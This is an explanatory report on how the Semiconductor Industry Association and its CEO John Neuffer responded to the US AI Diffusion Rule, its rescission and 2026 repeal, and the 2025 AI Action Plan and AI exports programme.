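# John Neuffer and the Semiconductor Industry Association on the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and the 2025 AI Action Plan

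## The AI Diffusion Rule, its rescission, and whom SIA represents

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", was a United States export regulation that limited how much advanced AI computing hardware companies could ship to most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In July the administration published an AI Action Plan that promotes exports of American AI technology. BIS removed most of the rule from the federal regulations only in November 2026.

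The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body of the US chip industry, was among the rule's critics.

### SIA and its members

John Neuffer joined SIA in 2015 and was its president and CEO in 2025, when the government issued the rule and then dropped it. The Milken Institute's short biography, *John Neuffer*, describes his job as leading the association's policy advocacy in Washington and in capitals abroad. The chair is a separate post held by an executive from a member company. SIA named its newest chair on 19 November 2026, in *John Forsyth, Cirrus Logic President and CEO, Elected Chair* (2026).

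SIA made its fullest statement on the rule in comments filed with BIS on 15 April 2025, which are the association's words and not Neuffer's own. SIA stated that its members account for more than 99 per cent of the US semiconductor industry by revenue (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). Its membership must therefore include Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, along with many companies that don't make AI chips.

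US chip companies earn roughly 75 per cent of their revenue from customers abroad, so a limit on exports affects most of what SIA's members earn. That figure covers chips of every sort, however, while the rule dealt with advanced AI processors and the machines built around them. Makers of AI processors stood to lose sales directly, and other chipmakers stood to lose them indirectly. As SIA pointed out, an AI server also contains power chips, signal converters and input-output controllers, so when Nvidia cannot ship a server, the suppliers of those parts lose sales too.

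The sums have grown since. SIA put worldwide chip sales at $517.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 24.1 per cent from the previous quarter (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*). August sales were 144.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to SIA figures in Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026). These totals cover all companies and all kinds of chip, so they show the size of the market but give little indication of what the rule would have cost SIA's members.

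### What the rule was for

In the summary of *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS called the expanded controls "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" and presented the accompanying exceptions as a way to ease exports to safe destinations. On its website, BIS wrote of cultivating "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". In the preamble, it promised to "address only the starkest risks identified at the frontier of AI development" and to leave most AI technology alone. SIA quoted this passage in order to dispute it.

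The rule aimed to keep the inputs for advanced AI systems away from adversaries and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, as the law firm Jenner & Block explained in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) placed the new rule at the end of a long series of such controls. But a chip sold lawfully to a third country could still be passed on to a forbidden buyer (diversion), or a Chinese company could rent it over a network (remote access). The caps were largely meant to close these indirect routes, which Axios called "backdoors" for Chinese firms in *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*.

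### Tiers, caps and exceptions

BIS sorted the world into three groups, which most commentators call tiers. Tier 1 was a list of 18 destinations, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. To qualify, a country needed a government that had acted to prevent diversion and an AI industry likely to use advanced models in ways that served American and allied interests. Buyers in Tier 1 faced almost no limit. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS left the existing chip restrictions on Tier 3 unchanged.

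All other countries were in Tier 2, where the rule would have changed the most. Tier 2 included India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as NATO members such as Poland and Czechia. Each Tier 2 country, whatever its population, had the same cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. BIS would track how much it had licensed for each country. Once the total reached the cap, BIS would review further applications with a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban for planning purposes.

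A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number it works on. Multiplying by bit length puts different modes of working on one scale, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the large AI models of 2023 and 2024, is a convenient example. Its specification comes to about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, leaving out a shortcut for matrices with many zeros that doubles the advertised speed. So:

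- TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips
- Small-order exception: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips

The 8-bit figure, about 1,979 trillion operations a second, gives the same TPP. Because BIS set the quota in computing power, it would have allowed fewer chips as chips got faster. For a processor with four times the H100's TPP, the cap would have been about 12,500 chips and the small-order exception about 425.

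The small-order exception was one of several license exceptions in the rule, which let an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a license. It allowed up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year to any one buyer in Tier 1 or Tier 2, if neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in Tier 3. For this limit, BIS treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a corporate group could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The allowance was enough for a university or mid-sized company to buy a useful cluster, but not for a company to build a large data center.

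BIS created the status of "universal validated end user" for the largest builders. A validated end user is a buyer that BIS vets in advance, so its suppliers do not need a licence for each shipment. The universal version was for companies from Tier 1 countries, in practice the big cloud providers, and it let them build in Tier 2 countries above the caps. In return they had to meet security standards, report to the government and, as Jenner & Block noted, keep 75 per cent of their AI computing power in Tier 1. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could thus have placed up to 250,000 of them outside Tier 1, five times the cap for a single country. American holders of the status also faced a limit on how much they could add in any one country, so they would have had to spread the chips across several.

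A Tier 2 government could also get more chips by reaching an understanding with Washington. Jenner & Block read the rule as partly a response to the ambitions of states like Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. For those states, the caps would have been a starting point for negotiation as much as a limit.

Under the rule, BIS also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. The control applied to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, unless their developers published the weights. Nobody could send controlled weights to Tier 3, and elsewhere only companies with headquarters in Tier 1 could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards.

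### From publication to the announcement of 13 May

BIS released the text on 13 January 2025 and published it in the Federal Register two days later. The rule took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, or until January 2026 for a few provisions on data centres. This left the next administration to decide whether to keep the rule. Repeal was not certain. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thought that keeping frontier AI from foreign adversaries might be "a rare area of common ground" between the two presidents.

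Public comments and compliance were both due on 15 May. SIA filed a month early to give the new administration time to change course, and in April seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. On 7 May news broke that the administration would withdraw it. A BIS spokesperson told Axios that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule" in its place. Nvidia's shares closed up more than 3 per cent. The administration was still working on the replacement, and chip companies did not know what form it would take.

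BIS officially announced the rescission on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, imposed new requirements on companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

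On the same day BIS issued three guidance documents, all of them concerned with China:

- The first warned companies about Chinese advanced chips, naming specific models of Huawei's Ascend line. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) identifies its legal basis as General Prohibition 10, which bars dealings in an item when a company knows that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. Using, buying or transporting such a chip could bring criminal or administrative penalties.
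- The second concerned American chips that train Chinese AI models. It drew on what Reed Smith (2025), another law firm, called the "catch-all controls", which depend on what the exporter knows about the end use. An exporter may need a licence if it knows that a model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another arms-embargoed country.
- The third listed warning signs of diversion and the checks that companies should make on their customers.

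Jenner & Block judged that the guidance largely restated existing policy, which seems right, since none of the three documents set a new numerical limit on what anyone could ship. Kharon, a compliance research firm, saw the administration taking "narrower aim at China's access". The administration was dropping the worldwide quota but keeping the older controls on China.

### Whether the government ever repealed the rule

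The May announcement did not repeal the rule, because an agency must issue another regulation to remove one from the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the press release, BIS "plans to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission". Commerce "announced" a rescission in one version of the release and "initiated" one in the other.

The formal step took eighteen months. BIS sent a draft final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had said the project would rescind portions of the AI Diffusion Rule and set up a more streamlined framework, but PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) described a regulation that would have required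 government approval for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. That sounds much like the rule it was meant to replace.

Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required the agency to submit it to Congress before it could take effect. GAO ruled on the question in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May 2026. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so there was nothing to review. Commerce argued that the order not to enforce only told the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO answered that an agency may set priorities among cases, but that a blanket refusal to apply a regulation to anybody suspends the duties it creates, and is therefore a rule. GAO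 also found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until BIS completed a repeal.

The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their shipments against the rule, even though the government had publicly disowned it, because the limitation period for export violations is five years. On that reasoning, a company that relied on the press release in June 2025 could in principle have faced a case as late as June 2030, under officials with a different view of the rule. There was no sign that BIS intended to bring such a case.

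BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in the Federal Register. This interim final rule "formally rescinds" the regulations behind the AI Diffusion Rule and also imposes new controls. The repeal took effect that day, so the AI Diffusion Rule was law for about 22 months, although BIS says it "has never been enforced". Speakers who called it rescinded in 2025 were describing the government's policy, since the regulations were still in place.

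The repeal also left parts of the rule in place. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the rule, including the controls on model weights and several license exceptions. It kept the exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and related equipment abroad, as well as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which applies US controls to certain goods made in other countries with American technology.

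## What SIA objected to and what it wanted instead

John Neuffer responded to the AI Diffusion Rule on the morning BIS released it, 13 January 2025. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's four-sentence *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), he objected that the government was rushing out a major policy change days before a new president took office, "without any meaningful input from industry", and that the rule could do lasting damage to the American economy "by ceding strategic markets to our competitors". He did not name the markets or the competitors, or mention tiers or caps. SIA made its detailed case in documents it issued unsigned or with other trade bodies.

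### The complaint about consultation

On 20 December 2024, SIA and four other technology associations, including the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), wrote to the White House about a rule they knew only from reports. In the joint letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), they objected to country caps and doubted that BIS had the capacity to run a worldwide licensing system. They also warned that governments in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East might turn to Chinese suppliers if they concluded that Washington wanted to hold them back.

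In early January, SIA asked the government to either publish a draft for comment or put the matter off, according to SemiMedia's *SIA* (2025). Fox News quoted SIA's advice to "hand over the policymaking process" to the incoming administration. On the day of Neuffer's statement, SIA also signed a letter to President Biden with five other groups, including the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC). In the letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), they asked him to stop issuing all last-minute technology rules.

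So the industry knew roughly what was coming and lobbied against it, but it never had an official draft to comment on. BIS used an interim final rule, in which the agency issues a binding rule first and takes comments afterwards. It was entitled to do so because Congress exempted export controls from the usual notice-and-comment requirements in 2018, so the complaint was about good practice rather than legality.

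Consultation might also have addressed a concern in the December letter. The associations feared that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including their competitors', to know whether a country had reached its cap. In the published rule, BIS took on that task.

### Tiers and caps

The Semiconductor Industry Association set out its position most fully in its early comments of 15 April 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, one of the people it was writing to, had already told senators in February that he had reservations about the rule and would review it. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports his remarks and lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and European Union officials among the critics. SIA asked for "a significant rethink" of the rule but did not explicitly ask for repeal, and most of its specific comments read like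 proposed amendments.

SIA's general objection was that BIS had misdescribed the rule. BIS had promised to address only the starkest risks at the frontier of AI, but SIA said the rule put a worldwide licensing system on mainstream computing products "regardless of use case or cluster size", including older chips that companies use for gaming, education and agriculture. SIA overstated the point about cluster size. The basic licence requirement did apply to small orders, but the small-order exception would have covered most of them, at least at first.

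SIA also saw no need for new country tiers, because US export regulations already sort countries into lettered groups, which several other control programmes use. It pointed to groups A:5 and A:6 as low-risk countries broadly aligned with American foreign policy. Replacing Tier 1 with those groups would have simplified the paperwork and, more importantly, exempted several large or fast-growing markets from the caps, including India and Poland in A:5 and Singapore in A:6.

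BIS did return to the established groups when it repealed the rule in November 2026. But Morrison Foerster reports that it also added licence requirements for five countries where it saw a risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore. The Trump administration therefore saw a risk of diversion in at least one country in SIA's low-risk groups.

SIA also wrote that "more than twenty NATO allies" were "inexplicably" in Tier 2, and the trade press repeated the figure. The correct number is 19. Of NATO's 32 members, 12 besides the United States were in Tier 1: Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The mistake is small and doesn't undermine SIA's point, since more than half of America's NATO allies would have been under caps. The word "inexplicably" is less fair, because a loyal ally could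 still fail BIS's tests on diversion or on its AI industry.

SIA criticized the caps themselves at greatest length, objecting that they were the same for countries as different as India and Luxembourg. A cap equal to about 50,000 H100s would have allowed Luxembourg one chip for roughly every 14 inhabitants and India one for every 29,000. That is an absurd way to share out computing power. SIA did not address whether the purpose was instead to stop anyone from assembling a very large cluster outside the trusted countries. A uniform cap is easier to defend if so, because 50,000 chips can train the same model in either place.

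SIA's better argument was that the cap would encourage buyers to order chips before they needed them. Suppose a cloud company needs 10,000 chips this year in a country with room for 50,000. If it waits, its rivals may use up the cap, and BIS will then review its application under a presumption of denial. So it applies at once, perhaps for 30,000. Its rivals do the same, and the cap fills with orders for chips that nobody needs yet. SIA added that a company might over-order to shut others out. The incentive follows directly from the cap's design, though SIA gave no evidence from earlier quotas, and licensing officers could have turned down requests that looked inflated.

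SIA also warned that one "hyperscaler", meaning one of the largest cloud companies, could use up a country's whole allowance. The companies most able to do this were also the most likely to become universal validated end users, which could build outside the caps. SIA objected to that route too, predicting a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud providers and arguing that the limits on American holders of this status did nothing to support new computing capacity at home. Smaller cloud companies would either find the cap already full or have to compete under it against much larger companies that were exempt.

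SIA also had two smaller objections. The first was that a data centre replacing failed chips one for one might need a licence for the new ones, which would count against the cap even though the country had gained no computing power. SIA also doubted that BIS had the resources to run the system while the government was cutting staff. The administration had recently decided to cut the agency's budget for the year by 10.5 per cent, according to Export Compliance Daily.

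### A threshold that faster chips outgrow

SIA also argued that the small-order exception would soon be too small. Some members had seen the TPP of their products rise nearly fourfold in two years and expected it to double or triple again. A yearly allowance equivalent to about 1,700 H100s would cover only about 425 chips with four times the TPP, and about 210 if TPP then doubled or 140 if it tripled.

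A buyer of 140 very fast chips has as much computing power as a buyer of 1,700 H100s, but SIA argued that a fixed limit on computing power would still gradually exclude the data centres BIS had meant the exception for, those not building frontier models. Developers of the most advanced models use more and faster chips every year, so a cluster that could train a leading model in 2024 is ordinary equipment a few years later.

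This is convincing if the danger lies in matching the best American systems, but much less so if it lies in what a given amount of computing power can do, since a model that can help design a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears. SIA did not say which danger it had in mind.

Neuffer made the same objection under his own name on 5 September 2025, this time to the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to certify that no American buyer was waiting before they exported advanced chips. In a letter to the leaders of Congress, Neuffer (2025) wrote that the bill would "codify and freeze already outdated technical performance thresholds" and extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries. He added that foreign customers might come to see American supply as unreliable and buy elsewhere, a more specific version of his January complaint.

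SIA found other faults in the exceptions:

- The small-order exception did not cover sales through distributors. BIS wanted to be sure that exporters knew who the final user was. SIA replied that the manufacturer usually knows anyway, because it cannot specify a data-centre system without knowing the customer's networking and power needs.
- For the same exception, BIS defined "ultimate consignee" as the parent company that ultimately owns the goods. Elsewhere in the export regulations the term means the party abroad that actually receives them.
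- The manufacturing exception covered development, production and storage, but not repair or refurbishment, which the regulations class as "use". A company could therefore ship a chip abroad for production without a licence and need one to ship it for repair.

These complaints come from people who fill in the forms, and they are among the most persuasive in the submission. BIS could have addressed all of them without giving up the caps.

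### Chips counted more than once

SIA's most original objection arose from a second regulation, which BIS published on 16 January 2025 and SIA calls the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Under the rule, BIS presumes that a logic chip is an advanced data-centre chip if the foundry used a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or non-planar transistors. The presumption also covers wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries print chips, and dies, the pieces that packaging companies cut from them.

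Chips rarely stay in one country during manufacture. A foundry may print the wafer in one country, a packaging company may cut and encase the dies in a second, and another company may finish the product in a third. Each crossing is an export, and under the two rules together each could carry a TPP figure that counted against the cap of the country it entered. In SIA's hypothetical case, chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million TPP appear in the records as 2.7 million, which is the result if three countries each count them once:

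- Real capacity: 0.9 million TPP, or about 57 H100s
- Recorded total: 3 × 0.9 million = 2.7 million TPP, or about 171 H100s

A country with a large packaging industry could therefore use up its cap with chips that were soon re-exported, leaving its own data centres with none to buy. SIA concluded that the recorded totals would be unrelated to a country's computing power or any threat it posed.

The logic is sound, but the size of the problem is uncertain. Taiwan and South Korea, where foundries make most of the world's advanced chips, were in Tier 1 and had no cap, so the problem would mainly have affected packaging countries such as Malaysia. The manufacturing exception also let companies ship many chips for production without a licence. BIS planned to track what it had licensed, so shipments under the exception might not have been counted. SIA did not estimate what share of shipments the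 exception would have covered.

It described a related problem that had no such remedy. If a chip's designer was not on BIS's approved list, the foundry and the packaging company could not rely on the designer's specifications, so they could not calculate the chip's TPP. They needed that figure to apply for a licence and to work out what counted against the cap. The repeal of November 2026 ended the caps, and therefore the double counting, but not the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made the presumption harder to overcome for chips from designers without approved or authorised status.

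### Four tests and an older list of requests

In place of the rule, SIA offered four tests for any future policy. It wanted controls that would:

- keep the United States the world leader in designing and making the chips behind AI;
- avoid encouraging foreign alternatives to American AI and chip technology, which lead customers to "design out" American products;
- reflect accurate data and market conditions, including a verifiable assessment of whether comparable foreign products are available in sufficient quantity to make a control ineffective;
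- be simple for companies to follow and for BIS to enforce.

None of the four tests covers whether a control keeps chips away from an adversary's armed forces, although SIA acknowledged that purpose in its opening paragraph. Having no rule would fully satisfy the fourth test and, by SIA's reasoning, probably the first two. SIA also asked for wider exceptions in many of its comments, which is in some tension with the fourth test because each exception helps the companies that qualify for it but makes the regulation longer.

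The third test has the most substance, because officials can check it. If a buyer can get an equally good chip from someone else, a control loses the American seller a sale and protects nobody. SIA's evidence on this was slight. It cited two newspaper reports, one about Alibaba's cloud business expanding abroad and one about a Huawei data centre in Egypt. These show Chinese companies looking for foreign customers, but not that those companies could supply comparable chips in quantity.

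SIA had made broader requests three months earlier in *Winning the Chip Race* (2025), its policy agenda for the new administration and Congress. Neuffer signed the introductory letter and asked in it for "stable and predictable policies" made in partnership with industry. On the unsigned page about export controls, SIA criticizes the Biden administration's slogan of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, and argues that the yard has grown much bigger.

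SIA wanted each control to serve a specific security objective. It also wanted the government to act together with the other countries that supply the same technology, because a control by one country alone lets foreign competitors take the orders. In October 2025, SIA was still asking BIS to avoid unilateral controls, in comments on a different rule about affiliates of blacklisted companies. Joint action makes sense for chipmaking machines, where Dutch and Japanese companies are major suppliers. It would help less with AI processors, because the rival suppliers that SIA worried about were largely Chinese and no agreement among allies would bind them.

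The agenda also called for easier trade with trusted partners, delayed start dates where possible, and regular consultation, including the revival of a dormant committee of industry leaders that advises on export controls. Perhaps its most useful request was for a full government review of whether past chip controls had achieved their aims and how far foreign customers had replaced American chips. SIA was right to want this measured, but by asking, it also admitted that nobody had done so properly. That fits poorly with its confident prediction in April that the AI Diffusion Rule "will lead to the design-out" of American chips around the world.

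In its April submission, SIA explained its objections to the rule but gave little detail about what should replace it. It called the small-order limit outdated but did not propose a new number or a formula for raising it. It wanted the caps removed or rethought but gave no detailed plan for stopping diversion through the countries they covered. It also did not discuss the controls on model weights, which is understandable because SIA represents companies that sell hardware and it described its comments as "non-exhaustive".

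### After the rescission

When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, Nvidia quickly responded, "We welcome the Administration's leadership and new direction on AI policy," according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Neuffer appears to have made no public statement on the rescission, either on SIA's website or in press coverage at the time.

David Isaacs, SIA's vice president of government affairs, submitted written testimony on supply chains and tariffs to the Senate Finance Committee the day after the announcement. *Testimony of David Isaacs* (Isaacs, 2025) does not mention the rescission, though he may well have finished the text before it happened. It proposes a semiconductor trade agreement among allied countries that would include aligning export controls and their enforcement.

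SIA's clearest public reaction came in June, when Aaron Woolf, its director of global policy for economic security, complained that the lack of a formal repeal was "creating a fair amount of regulatory uncertainty for our industry" (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say*, 2025). Some companies had heard that they could still use the license exceptions in the rule BIS had promised to rescind. Some SIA members were not even sure whether the 2022 and 2023 chip controls still applied.

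The guidance BIS issued with the rescission had added to the confusion. It warned companies against any action "with respect to" certain advanced Chinese chips, a phrase Woolf said lawyers could read in different ways. A company that ships ordinary, uncontrolled goods often cannot tell whether a customer uses one of those chips, so it could not be sure a routine sale was lawful. SIA asked BIS to publish answers to common questions, and a BIS official said some were on the way. Woolf did credit the administration with "openness" to members' specific questions, and SIA had received briefings at which it passed on members' concerns anonymously.

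Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official who spoke at the same advisory committee meeting, was blunter. "Either fix it or don't," she said, adding that she would advise a client to comply with the rules as published. Although the industry had got rid of the rule in practice, it still could not safely ignore it.

Companies waited almost a year for a clear answer to one of Woolf's questions. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a licence requirement dating from November 2023 remained fully in force, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. The requirement covers advanced chips for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receives them in another country. BIS finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through another interim final rule, which took effect on publication, before the public could comment.

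## SIA on the AI Action Plan and the export programme

While BIS was deciding what to do with the AI Diffusion Rule, the White House was gathering ideas for a broader policy, the AI Action Plan. President Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025, and his science office invited the public to suggest what it should contain. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) replied on 14 March with a submission that included its January policy agenda, preceded by three pages of argument and followed by two pages of further requests. The submission is unsigned, so its words are attributable to the association, not to Neuffer.

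### What SIA asked for

SIA conceded that export controls are "important and necessary tools for safeguarding national security". But it argued that security also depends on the rest of the world using the American technology stack, the layers of an AI system from chips to applications. It therefore wanted limits on the spread of American chips to be "as minimally disruptive as possible", with transparent licensing and advice from industry, so that customers do not conclude that American suppliers are unreliable.

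Chip sales matter to security because they fund research. According to the attached agenda, US chip companies spend about 20 per cent of revenue on research and development and a similar share on plant and equipment. On those averages, $1 billion in lost exports would mean roughly $200 million less for research if nobody else bought the chips. When American data centres are waiting for the same processors, a blocked export becomes a domestic sale and the company's revenue barely changes.

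SIA also complained that chips had become "the primary – if not singular – target" of efforts to restrict AI, and it cited the AI developer Anthropic among those proposing more such controls. It pointed out that chipmakers cannot control remote access. SIA did not ask for limits on remote access, but it was plainly inviting officials to look beyond its own members. BIS did so in November 2026, in the regulation that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

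SIA's domestic requests were more specific. A 25 per cent tax credit for building chip factories, Section 48D of the tax code, was due to expire in 2026. SIA wanted Congress to extend it and broaden it to cover chip design and research. It cited an official estimate that ten more years of the credit would cost about $8.4 billion, though that estimate was for the existing credit, not the broader one SIA wanted. It also wanted Congress to fund federal research at the levels already authorised, which it said were more than $10 billion above actual spending. SIA and the consultancy Oxford Economics projected that the economy would add 3.85 million technical jobs by the end of 2030 and that 1.4 million of them might go unfilled. SIA asked the government to train more technicians and engineers and to let more foreign graduates stay.

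SIA also wanted the government to favour US-made chips in its AI spending, including the older and simpler chips that many of its members make. The model was a January 2025 order by President Biden that asked developers of AI data centres on federal land to use a share of advanced processors made in the United States. SIA further proposed that agencies buy AI systems from more than one vendor and promote hardware that works with other companies' products. As the market leader, Nvidia has the least to gain from either idea, which suggests that SIA was not speaking only for Nvidia.

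### What the White House adopted

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. It has three "pillars", which the law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists as accelerating innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. SIA's main requests fared as follows:

| SIA's request, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Result |
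|---|---|---|
| Promote American chips and AI abroad | Full-stack export packages for allies | Match |
| Faster permits; fewer unrelated conditions on chip grants | Both | Match |
| More skilled workers, including foreign graduates | Training for Americans; nothing on immigration | Partial match |
| Full funding for chip research | Priority for AI research; no sum for chip research | Partial match |
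| Extend and widen the chip factory tax credit | Nothing | Absent |
| Federal preference for US-made chips | Nothing | Absent |
| Review whether past chip controls worked | Nothing | Absent |
| Minimally disruptive controls | New controls on chipmaking subsystems; work on chip location checks | Against SIA |
| Controls agreed with other supplier countries | Pressure on allies to match US controls | Partly against SIA |

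Congress had separately raised the tax credit to 35 per cent earlier in July but had not changed its expiry date. In April 2026 the credit was still due to expire that year, and one industry witness at a hearing covered by S&P Global called its expiry a potential disaster for manufacturers.

The matches do not show that SIA influenced the plan. Its submission carries a notice that the government may reuse the contents without attribution, so the plan could have used SIA's wording without crediting it. Other groups also saw their own requests in the plan. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*, a list of endorsements issued the next day, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, and the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors wrote that several reflected its own. Anthropic also called for "maintaining strong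 export controls", so organisations that disagreed about chip exports could both claim success. President Trump had also already begun to promote exports before the plan. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule and the AI deals he announced with Gulf states foreshadowed this shift.

Neither SIA nor Neuffer is on the list of endorsements, and Neuffer appears to have made no statement on the plan when it came out. The list does include the chip companies Micron and Arm, as well as SIIA, which had signed the December 2024 letter with SIA. SIA and Neuffer probably did not disapprove of the plan, because six weeks later Neuffer cited it in an argument with Congress.

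The AI Action Plan agrees most closely with SIA on exports. It directs the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for friends and allies, which the trade publication MeriTalk picked out as one of the plan's main goals. The plan says that turning away countries that want American technology would be "an unforced error" because those countries would go to rivals. This is nearly the same as SIA's argument about designing out American products.

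PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reported that, to qualify for the offer, a country has to join what the White House calls "America's AI Alliance". The deals must also meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", which the law firm Crowell & Moring expected to resemble the terms of the Gulf agreements. The administration had dropped a published quota that applied to every Tier 2 country and was now negotiating with buyers one at a time. This could mean more sales for a chip company, but it is hard to call the process more transparent.

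The White House also wanted tighter enforcement. It told Commerce to work with industry on location verification, features that show which country a chip is in. It also called for controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restrict the major machines but not many of the components inside them, so a restricted country can buy parts and build its own machines.

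These controls would achieve little if companies in other countries supplied the same parts. The AI Action Plan therefore called for allies to "follow U.S. controls, and not backfill", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China*. Backfilling means selling what American companies may not. The plan proposed using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs against allies that backfilled. WorldECR (2025), a trade-controls journal, drew attention to the verb "induce" in the passage on allies.

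Pressure on allies could produce the joint controls that SIA asked for in its January agenda. It could also backfire in the way SIA feared, because a foreign manufacturer can avoid the foreign direct product rule by removing American technology from its products.

### How the export programme works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on the day the plan came out. It gave Commerce 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program, and Commerce launched it on 21 October 2025, the ninetieth day. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the order, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a full-stack package includes AI models, security software, systems for preparing data, hardware such as chips and servers, and services such as cloud computing. David Isaacs, not Neuffer, gave SIA's public response three days after the launch.

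Commerce first asked the public how the programme should work. Its 28 October notice in the Federal Register (2025) allowed one month for replies. In the Consumer Technology Association's *Request for Extension of Comment Deadline* (2025), a group of trade associations objected that the deadline fell at the end of Thanksgiving week. SEMI, a separate chip industry body, sent its response on 13 December.

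The call for proposals opened on 1 April 2026 and closed on 30 June. The Department of Commerce wanted "pre-set" consortia, groups of companies ready to supply the whole AI stack to foreign markets on a continuing basis. It excluded Chinese companies and technology, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications.

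On 16 November 2026 Commerce announced the first 33 consortia, about 42 per cent of the applications. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The software company Salesforce leads one of the consortia. Its package combines Salesforce's cloud architecture, a subsidiary's data tools, and AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

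American commercial diplomats will offer the chosen packages to foreign governments from what officials call a menu. The consortia also receive:

- support from US officials in talks with foreign governments;
- faster reviews of their export licence applications;
- referrals to federal lenders, which could include the Export-Import Bank's ExportAI initiative, launched in May 2026, according to Pillsbury.

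The programme speeds up licence applications for exporters that Commerce selects, but they still need a licence. SIA had asked for a clearer process for all exporters.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, worried that the programme could become a gatekeeper for exports. This could happen without anyone intending it, because BIS has a limited number of licensing officers and each application they move to the front delays the others. If the delays grow long enough, companies will in practice have to join a consortium to sell abroad. Large companies can assemble a full stack or find partners, but a small chip designer depends on being invited. A second type of membership should reduce this risk. From 30 November 2026, companies could apply as an "on-demand" consortium for a single deal, supplying only the layers the buyer needs.

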